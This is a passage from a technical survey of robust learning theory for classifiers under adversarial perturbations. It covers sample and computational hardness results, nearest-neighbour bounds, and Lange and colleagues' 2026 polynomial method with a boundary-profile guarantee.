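*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) trains an ordinary classifier on randomly perturbed examples, then replaces its answer at each input z with its majority answer over the ball of radius γr around z. If z is within r of x, this ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and makes up a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^d of its volume. The majority answer can be wrong only if the ordinary classifier is wrong on at least half of the smaller ball. The ordinary classifier's error on randomly perturbed inputs must therefore be about (1 + 1/γ)^d times smaller than ε, and the number of examples needed grows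 by the same factor. For γ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, that factor is about 10^3199.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) reduces the dependence on V to a linear one without extra assumptions on H. According to Montasser, its bound is about V·(ln V + d·ln(1 + 1/γ))/ε, so the factor for γ = 0.1 falls to about 7,400. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extends such bounds to any space with a distance, using a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the space.

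The 2026 theorems need fewer examples and no tolerance. Tolerance still allows a simpler classifier, because Ashtiani and colleagues' learner outputs one close to a member of H. Even with tolerance, no learner that must output a member of H can always succeed.

### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

The 2026 theorems compare robust and ordinary learning, each on its own worst-case distribution. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning may need very few examples while robust learning needs many.

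Schmidt and colleagues gave the standard example in 2018. Two Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ, every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation s. A linear classifier uses the average of the n training examples as its weights, after the examples in the negative class have their signs flipped. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can lower the classifier's score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. When n is small, the weights are mostly noise of size s/√n, which increases this sum without helping to separate the classes. The classifier becomes robust only when r·s/√n is below about 1, which takes about r²s² examples.

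For d = 3,072 and s = 3.7, a single example gives an ordinary error of about 0.01% but a robust error of 98% at r = 0.5. With three examples the robust error is about 37%, and with ten it is about 0.02%. One example is enough for ordinary learning until the noise s grows to roughly d^(1/4), and at that noise level robust learning needs about r²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner needs at least about r²√d/log d examples, so no other learner can do much better.

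The gap can be exponential. The construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, resembles the earlier grid with arbitrary labels. Each input consists of random signs, which act as the grid position, and a tiny last number that reveals the label. A robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule that links signs to labels, but with ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 input numbers, n examples cover at most 1/64 of the sign patterns. With 23 input numbers, no learner can learn a robust classifier from 50,000 examples.

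This agrees with the 2026 theorems because the class of all such rules has VC dimension 2^(d−1). The class that makes ordinary learning easy contains no robust classifier.

### How many examples nearest neighbour needs

Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier is correct and robust at ℓ∞ radius r on the whole population. Then a nearest-neighbour classifier with at least 37·⌈1/r⌉^d examples has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius r/2.

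The proof divides the cube into ⌈1/r⌉^d boxes of width at most r. If a new input's box contains a training point, that point is at most r away, while every training point with a different label is at least 2r away. The nearest-neighbour certificate is half the difference between these distances, so it is at least r/2. A box that holds a share p of the population contains no training point with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that a new input falls in that box and finds it empty is p·(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(e·n). Summed over all boxes, the probability that a new input falls in an empty box is at most ⌈1/r⌉^d/(e·n), which is 1% for the stated n.

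If the whole population behind CIFAR-10 were as well separated as the training set, r would be 0.106 and the bound would be 37·10^3072 examples. Real images fill far less of the cube than this bound allows for. Prach and Lampert measured the ℓ2 distance from a test image to its nearest training image and found that, as the training set grows, this distance shrinks as it would in a space of about 28 dimensions. At that rate, bringing the typical distance down to about 1 would still take at least 10^31 images.

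If labels follow a fixed rule and the classes are separated, nearest neighbour approaches the best possible regions as the training set grows. The training points of each class gradually fill the region where that class occurs, so the certified radius at a new input tends to half the input's distance from the nearest region of another class. This limit is the population version of Dᵢ/2.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove a more general result that allows noisy labels. Their limit classifier gives each input its most probable label where data occur, and elsewhere the label of the nearest point where data occur. Its robust regions are the largest possible in the sense explained earlier for training points. They prove that, under suitable conditions, nearest-neighbour votes and kernel classifiers, which weight each training point's vote by its distance from the input, converge to this limit.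 With noisy labels, the number of neighbours that vote must grow with n, but more slowly than n. These results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without bound, and the estimate of 10^31 images shows how much data it can take to get close to the limit.

### Measured gains from more data

Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz-bounded networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using the same total computation for each. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points, up to about 62% on the full set. Certified accuracy also rose with the logarithm of the number of examples on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, except when it was near chance or near 100%. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its gains levelled off.

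The two researchers went beyond 50,000 images by adding up to a million generated by a diffusion model. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains shrank for networks of fixed size. The best result they cite with a million generated images is 78.1%, from a more carefully designed network. If accuracy had risen five points with each of the 4.4 doublings from 50,000 to 1.05 million images, it would have reached about 84%. The lower quality of generated images may explain part of the difference. The 78.1% result also benefited from outside data, because a model trained on 940 million images filtered the generated ones.

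The networks were large enough for the original images. When trained without the usual random cropping and flipping, a fully connected Lipschitz-bounded network reached almost 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set at radius 1, which is 71% of R*. Its certified accuracy on test images was far lower at every radius. Training can therefore come fairly close to the limit set by the training data, and most of the shortfall on test images is a failure to generalize.

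CIFAR-10 also contains features that only ordinary classifiers can use. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these labelled 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 account for 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only those reached 43%. Removing components 17 to 512 lowered ordinary accuracy from 94% to 86% and certified accuracy from 62% to 35%. As in the construction with random signs, small features predict the label well and large ones are harder to learn from.

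### Certifying that the answer is correct

The certificates discussed so far prove that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. In 2023, Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma obtained certificates of correctness by also assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class H and that the training labels follow that rule.

The true rule is one of the classifiers in H that fit the training examples, so wherever these classifiers all agree, their answer is correct. If they all give the same answer throughout a ball around x, that answer is correct for every input in the ball. The radius of the largest such ball is the distance from x to the nearest input where two of the classifiers disagree or their common answer changes.

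A learner that is never wrong can guarantee a label only at points where all the remaining classifiers agree. If two of them disagree at a point, either could be the true rule with the same training data, so any label guaranteed there would be wrong under one of them.

In the earlier example with inputs between 0 and 1, let H be the set of all thresholds, let a be the largest training input labelled 0, and let b be the smallest labelled 1. Every threshold between a and b fits the training data. An input x below a is certified correct and stable within radius a − x, and an input x above b is certified within radius x − b. With n training examples, the learner certifies about a fraction 1 − 2r − 2/n of inputs at radius r. For 100 examples and r = 0.03, this is 92%, and the maximum possible for this distribution is 94%. Balcan and colleagues also prove good guarantees for linear classifiers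 on log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians.

The certificate depends on the assumption about H. If H can label any finite set of inputs in every way, the remaining classifiers disagree on every input outside the training set, and the learner certifies nothing new. One could assume instead that real images with different labels are always at least 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm, as in the CIFAR-10 training set. Any real image closer than 2.83 to a training image would then share its label. But Prach and Lampert's estimate implies that a test image is typically about 9 away from the nearest training image, and that reducing this distance to 2.83 would take about 2·10^18 training images.

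### Whether a program can be the learner

The theorems above concern how many examples are needed, and they allow learners that no program can implement. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, require both the learner and the classifiers it outputs to be programs that always halt. They construct a class that a program can learn in the ordinary sense, and that can be learned robustly when the learner need not be a program, but that no program can learn robustly. This holds even though a program can decide whether any given perturbation is allowed.

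Their proof turns learning into a question of logic. For each formula there are three inputs:

- a, with label 1 and probability ½
- b, with label 1 and probability 1/6
- c, with label 0 and probability ⅓

The attacker can turn a into any odd number and c into b. The attacker can also turn c into the j-th odd number if the j-th proof in a fixed list proves the formula. Checking a given proof is mechanical, so an algorithm can decide whether a given perturbation is allowed.

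If the formula has no proof, c conflicts only with b, and the best classifier answers 0 at b, with an error of 1/6. If the formula has a proof, c also conflicts with a, and the best classifier accepts an error at c and answers 1 at b, with a total error of 1/3. In both cases, the wrong answer at b adds at least 1/6 to the error. If a learner's error is always less than 1/6 above the optimum, its answer at b therefore shows whether the formula has a proof, which no program can decide for all formulas of first-order logic.

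This example has no perfectly robust classifier. A second construction covers the realizable case, but only for learners that must output a member of H. It uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

Being able to compute the robustness of every classifier in H is neither sufficient nor necessary for robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues give a class for which a program can compute whether any classifier is correct and robust at any input, yet no program that must output a member of H can learn the class robustly when the data may contain conflicts. For another class, no program can compute this for every classifier, but a program can still learn robustly by searching only a subclass whose robustness is computable and which always contains an optimal classifier. Restricting the search to Lipschitz-bounded networks is a similar strategy, although they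 may not include the best classifier.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved a related result in 2022 for problems in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. For some well-behaved problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but no training algorithm can find them, even if it makes random choices and has unlimited data. For any whole number k above 2, some problems have no algorithm that can reliably compute a network correct to k digits. For these problems, an algorithm can reach k − 1 digits only with arbitrarily many training examples, but needs only a limited number for k − 2 digits.

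Neither result rules out a program that learns to classify 8-bit images robustly. Gourdeau and colleagues assume that there are infinitely many inputs and that the perturbation rules encode proofs or running programs. Colbrook and colleagues assume real-valued data that an algorithm can read only approximately. There are finitely many 8-bit images of a given size, so a program could in principle find the best robust fit to a training set by exhaustive search, although the search would take far too long on any computer.

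## Learning a robust classifier in feasible time

For some tasks, no efficient learner can do much better than guessing, even though a very robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, however, a learner can find a robust classifier in nearly the time it takes to find an ordinary one.

### A class difference hidden along one direction

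*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: there may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too many examples, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The paper proves that computation alone can be the obstacle.

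In a simplified version of their task, the class affects only the position of an input x along one secret direction v. For class 1, v·x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For class 0, it is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. In all perpendicular directions, both classes are standard Gaussian. Anyone who knows v can assign x the class of the position nearest to v·x. Every input then has a robust radius of at least 0.366, half the gap between 1 and √3.

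A learner that does not know v has little information for finding it. Along v, both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. The classes first differ in the fourth moment, the average of (v·x)⁴, which is 1 for class 1 and 3 for class 0. Along a direction whose angle to v has cosine c, the fourth moments differ by only 2c⁴. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, c is typically about 1/√3072, so the difference is about 2·10⁻⁷.

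A learner with enough examples could still detect a difference of that size. Bubeck and colleagues therefore make the two classes agree on a number of moments that grows as a power of d, which makes the difference exponentially small. Matching more moments on a line forces the classes closer together, so the researchers hide a subspace of many dimensions instead, which lets them make the robust radius as large as they choose.

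A learner could try a fine grid of directions and keep the one with the lowest robust error on the training set. Roughly d examples are enough for this, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the grid has exponentially many directions, so the obstacle is running time rather than the number of examples. Adding a tiny number that encodes the label, as in Prach and Lampert's construction, makes ordinary learning easy but does not help a robust learner.

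The hardness proof covers only learners that use *statistical queries*. Instead of seeing individual examples, such a learner asks for the population average of a function of the input and label, and receives an answer that may be off by up to τ. Most standard methods can work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning takes exponentially many queries, even if τ is exponentially small and the required radius is tiny. The proof relies on no unproved hypothesis, but it does not apply to learners that don't use statistical queries, such as nearest neighbour. Bubeck and colleagues expect nearest neighbour to need exponentially many examples here as well, but they have not proved it.

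### Hardness from cryptography

Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for some tasks. One such task uses a pseudorandom function F, which has a secret key and whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. Each input with label b contains a random string s and one extra bit, encoded together with an error-correcting code. The extra bit is F(s) if b = 0 and the opposite of F(s) if b = 1. The input ends with a tiny number that reveals b.

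Anyone who has the key can correct the errors, compute F(s), compare it with the stored bit and recover b, even after a perturbation comparable in length to the input. A learner without the key can use the tiny number, but an attacker will set it to zero. The rest of the input then looks the same for both labels, so an efficient learner can do no better than guess. Trying every key would succeed with about as many examples as the key has bits, but would take exponential time.

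Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for a task that allows radii this large. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) showed that hardness follows if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they can exist only if P ≠ NP. The same paper gives another construction based on learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a hidden linear rule on bits from partly wrong answers.

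Computational hardness can also limit the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attach a digital signature to every input and let the classifier reject inputs with invalid signatures. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature for an altered input, but an attacker with unlimited time can find one by exhaustive search. This does not enlarge the certified radius, which must cover every perturbation, including those an efficient attacker could not find.

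### Why polynomial regression can be accurate but fragile

Neither the hidden direction nor the coded strings can occur in Gaussian data, and a well-understood method, polynomial regression, can be used to learn a classifier. It fits a polynomial P to labels of 0 and 1 by minimizing the average of |P(x) − y|, then picks a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and answers 1 wherever P(x) ≥ t. If P is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the probability of a wrong answer at x is exactly |P(x) − y|, so the classifier's expected error equals the polynomial's average loss.

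The method is *agnostic*, meaning that the labels need not follow any rule in the class considered. It is designed to achieve an error within ε of the lowest in that class. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed in 2008 that P can have a low degree if little of the Gaussian distribution lies near the boundaries of the classifiers in the class. This is true of robust classifiers, so classes of them are easy to learn accurately.

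But the learned classifier need not belong to the class, and may be far less robust than the classifiers that do. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of a polynomial that multiplies 1/ε² of the input numbers and whose sign decides the answer. For ε = 0.1, it multiplies 100 numbers, and the answer changes if any one of them changes sign. At r = 0.01, its boundary volume is the probability that at least one of 100 standard Gaussian numbers is within 0.01 of zero, which is 55%. A half-space, the region on one side of a plane, has a boundary volume of at most 0.8% at the same radius. Regression will not necessarily produce such a polynomial, but nothing in the method prevents it.

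### Correcting the polynomial for half-spaces

Lange and Vasilyan solved this problem in 2025 for half-spaces. Their method works for any log-concave input distribution with light tails, mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. It adds constraints to the regression that limit how often random noise changes the answer, and in particular the share of *isolated* inputs, where noise changes the answer most of the time. After rounding the polynomial to a classifier, the method uses a form of randomized smoothing to flip the answer at isolated inputs.

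The resulting classifier has an error within O(ε) of the best half-space's error and a boundary volume of O(r + ε). The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for polynomial regression without robustness, where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

An efficient deterministic verifier can also check the classifier's robustness at individual inputs, assuming P = BPP, the widely believed conjecture that randomness does not let programs solve more problems in polynomial time. The verifier rejects every input at which the classifier is not robust at radius r, and accepts all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs. A customer could therefore check the robustness of a classifier trained by an untrusted company, but would still have to trust the company's claim about its accuracy.

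The method relies on half-spaces having no isolated inputs, because noise moves an input across a single plane with probability at most ½. A thin band between two parallel planes does have isolated inputs. If the band's width is r/100, noise on the scale of r carries almost every input in the band out of it, so the correction erases the band. If r is much larger than ε, this adds more error than the accuracy guarantee allows.

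### An extra coordinate for distance

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, remove the restriction to half-spaces. For standard Gaussian inputs, they compete with the best classifier of *boundary profile* K, meaning one whose boundary volume is at most K·r at every radius r.

The answer can change within r of x only if the threshold lies between the smallest and largest values of P on the ball of radius r around x. When the threshold is random, the expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average difference between these values, so this average is a natural quantity to constrain. But computing the largest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. A Lipschitz bound on P would be easier to handle but would exclude accurate polynomials, which must rise steeply from near 0 to near 1 at the boundary.

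The solution is to give the polynomial one more input, a, that represents distance. For a classifier f, let B(x, a) be the label at x after the region labelled 1 has expanded by a distance a, or shrunk by |a| if a is negative. For example, if x is a point on a line and f(x) = 1 when x ≥ 0, then B(x, a) = 1 when x + a ≥ 0. B(x, r) and B(x, −r) are the largest and smallest values of f within r of x, so they differ only near the boundary. The exception is a possible tie when the boundary is exactly r from x.

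The training examples contain labels but no distances, so they give B only at a = 0. However, B never decreases if a grows by at least as much as x moves. The learner can impose a version of this rule on a polynomial Q(x, a). It solves a convex optimization problem:

- Minimize the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|.
- Keep the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) below a constant times K·r.
- Require the slope of Q in a to be at least the length of its gradient in x.

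The slope condition makes it possible to certify the whole ball with two evaluations of Q. Let z be an input within r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), a falls by r and the input changes by at most r. By the slope condition, the fall in a lowers Q by at least as much as the change in the input can raise it, so Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument from (x, −r) to (z, 0) gives Q(z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Any threshold outside the interval between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) therefore gives the same answer throughout the ball.

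An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed both this lifting to an extra coordinate and the method of partitioning the input space that the final step uses.

### Smoothing the certificate

Lange and colleagues limit only the average squared violation of the slope condition, where the violation is the amount by which the gradient in x exceeds the slope in a. They do not show that an accurate polynomial can satisfy the condition everywhere. They then replace Q with a smoothed polynomial P, whose value at each point is the average of Q under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in both x and a.

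A small average violation could still hide a large violation inside a particular ball, and smoothing rules this out for most balls. The noise distributions around two nearby points overlap, so their averages are related. If the smoothed squared violation at (x, 0) is at most e^(−2r²/σ²), then P's violation at any (z, a) with z within r of x and |a| ≤ r is at most

√(e^(−2r²/σ²)) · e^(r²/σ²) = 1.

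When a changes by r along a path, a violation of at most 1 adds at most r to the bound. The values of P on the ball therefore lie between P(x, −r) − r and P(x, r) + r. The limit on the average violation ensures that this argument fails for at most a fraction K·r/4 of inputs.

The choice of σ determines the running time. Smoothing the ideal function B introduces an error of about K·σ, so σ must be proportional to ε/K. The polynomial must then approximate the smoothed B closely enough to keep the violation below its exponentially small limit. This takes a degree of about 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, or

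K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴.

A polynomial of degree k in d + 1 variables has at most about d^k coefficients, and the running time is d^O(k).

### From a polynomial to a classifier

A random threshold has low expected error and low expected boundary volume, but there may be no single threshold for which both are low. At least four fifths of the thresholds have an error and a boundary volume of at most ten times their averages. This is good enough if the best classifier makes no errors, but otherwise the error could be ten times the best achievable.

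Lange and colleagues instead combine three thresholds. Each threshold can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its error and its certified bound on boundary volume. The average of all these points is also a weighted average of at most three of them, so choosing among those three thresholds at random with the same weights would reproduce the average error and the average bound. However, the final classifier should be deterministic.

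The method cuts the space into parallel strips and assigns one of the three thresholds to each. A cake-cutting theorem from fair division guarantees that at most 24 cuts are enough to give each threshold its proper share of the errors and of the inputs without a certificate. Inputs near a cut may also lose robustness, but the cuts add at most 48r/√(2π), or about 19r, to the boundary volume.

### The guarantee and its cost

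With high probability, the final classifier's error is within ε of that of the best classifier with boundary profile K, and its boundary volume at radius r is O(K·r). The running time is d^Õ(K²/ε²) for K·r up to about ε, and at most d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) for any radius, because the guarantee is trivial for r above 1/K.

The table gives this general running time for several classes. The lower bounds apply to learners that use statistical queries. Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

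| Classifiers | Boundary profile K | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with boundary profile K | K | d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(K²/ε²) |
| Balls | O(1) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Intersections or unions of m half-spaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | O(√log d) | d^Õ(log d/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| Any combination of m half-spaces or m balls | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
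| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |

A combination of m half-spaces can change its output only at the boundary of one of the half-spaces. Its boundary volume is therefore at most the sum of theirs, which gives K = O(m). Intersections of half-spaces have a much smaller profile.

The lower bounds hold even for learners that need not be robust. For the whole class with boundary profile K, the exponent of the running time matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when K·r is at most about ε. In that range, requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the exponent for a statistical-query learner. At larger radii there is a gap between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴, and for boxes the gap is wide at every radius.

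The running time is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but very impractical. With d = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, d^(K²/ε²) is about 10^349. The radii are also small compared with the distances between inputs. The bound on the effect of the cuts is useful only when r is below about 0.05, while two random Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions are typically 78 apart. Much of this gap comes from the distribution, since even for a half-space through the origin, 68% of inputs lie within distance 1 of the boundary.

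Lange and colleagues extend the method beyond Gaussian distributions to strongly log-concave ones, whose densities fall off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The extension assumes a theorem on polynomial approximation that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026.

### Repairing a supplied classifier

A user can apply the same method to replace a classifier from an untrusted supplier. The user draws new Gaussian inputs, labels them with the supplied classifier and learns a replacement from these labels. The replacement has a boundary volume of O(K·r) even if the original has many adversarial examples. It agrees with the original on most inputs if the original is close to a classifier with boundary profile K.

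*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, 2026, joint work with Cai, Mamali, Sotiraki and Yu) presents *testable sanitization*, which repairs a classifier without assuming anything about the distribution of the inputs. The algorithm can query the classifier at any input and draw samples from the data distribution. It either rejects the classifier as too risky or returns a robust one that gives the same answer on nearly all inputs. It must accept every classifier in a chosen class, such as those with a small boundary volume.

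According to the STOC (2026) abstract, a small boundary volume alone does not allow the repaired classifier to be arbitrarily close to the original. How close it can be depends on the size of the boundary, and this dependence is essentially unavoidable. If the boundary is also smooth, the algorithm can reach any accuracy, though Lange and colleagues note that this also requires a limit on the radius.

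Making no assumptions about the data greatly reduces the radius. If the supplied classifier has a small boundary volume at radius r, the repaired one has a guarantee only at about r/√d. With d = 3,072, a radius of 1.41 would shrink to about 0.025, ignoring constants. Lange and colleagues report that this loss is unavoidable in the general setting, up to logarithmic factors. Their method keeps the full radius and loses only a constant factor in boundary volume, but it requires the Gaussian assumption and a target classifier whose boundary volume is small at every radius.

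### Learning without assumptions about the data

Sanitization starts from a classifier that already labels every input. Without assumptions about the distribution, a learner that has only labelled examples may need exponentially many of them, even if every candidate classifier is very robust.

Lange and colleagues demonstrate this with an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings that all differ from one another in many places. With 3,072 bits, there is a code of more than 10^174 strings in which any two differ in at least 768 places, so their ℓ2 distance is at least √768, or about 27.7. The inputs are drawn uniformly from this code. Balls of radius 13.8 around the strings do not overlap, so every labelling of the strings has a classifier that is correct and robust at that radius on all of them.

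The label of one string gives no information about the label of any other. After n examples, a learner has seen at most n of the labels and can only guess the rest. It must see about half of the strings to label even three quarters of new inputs correctly on average.
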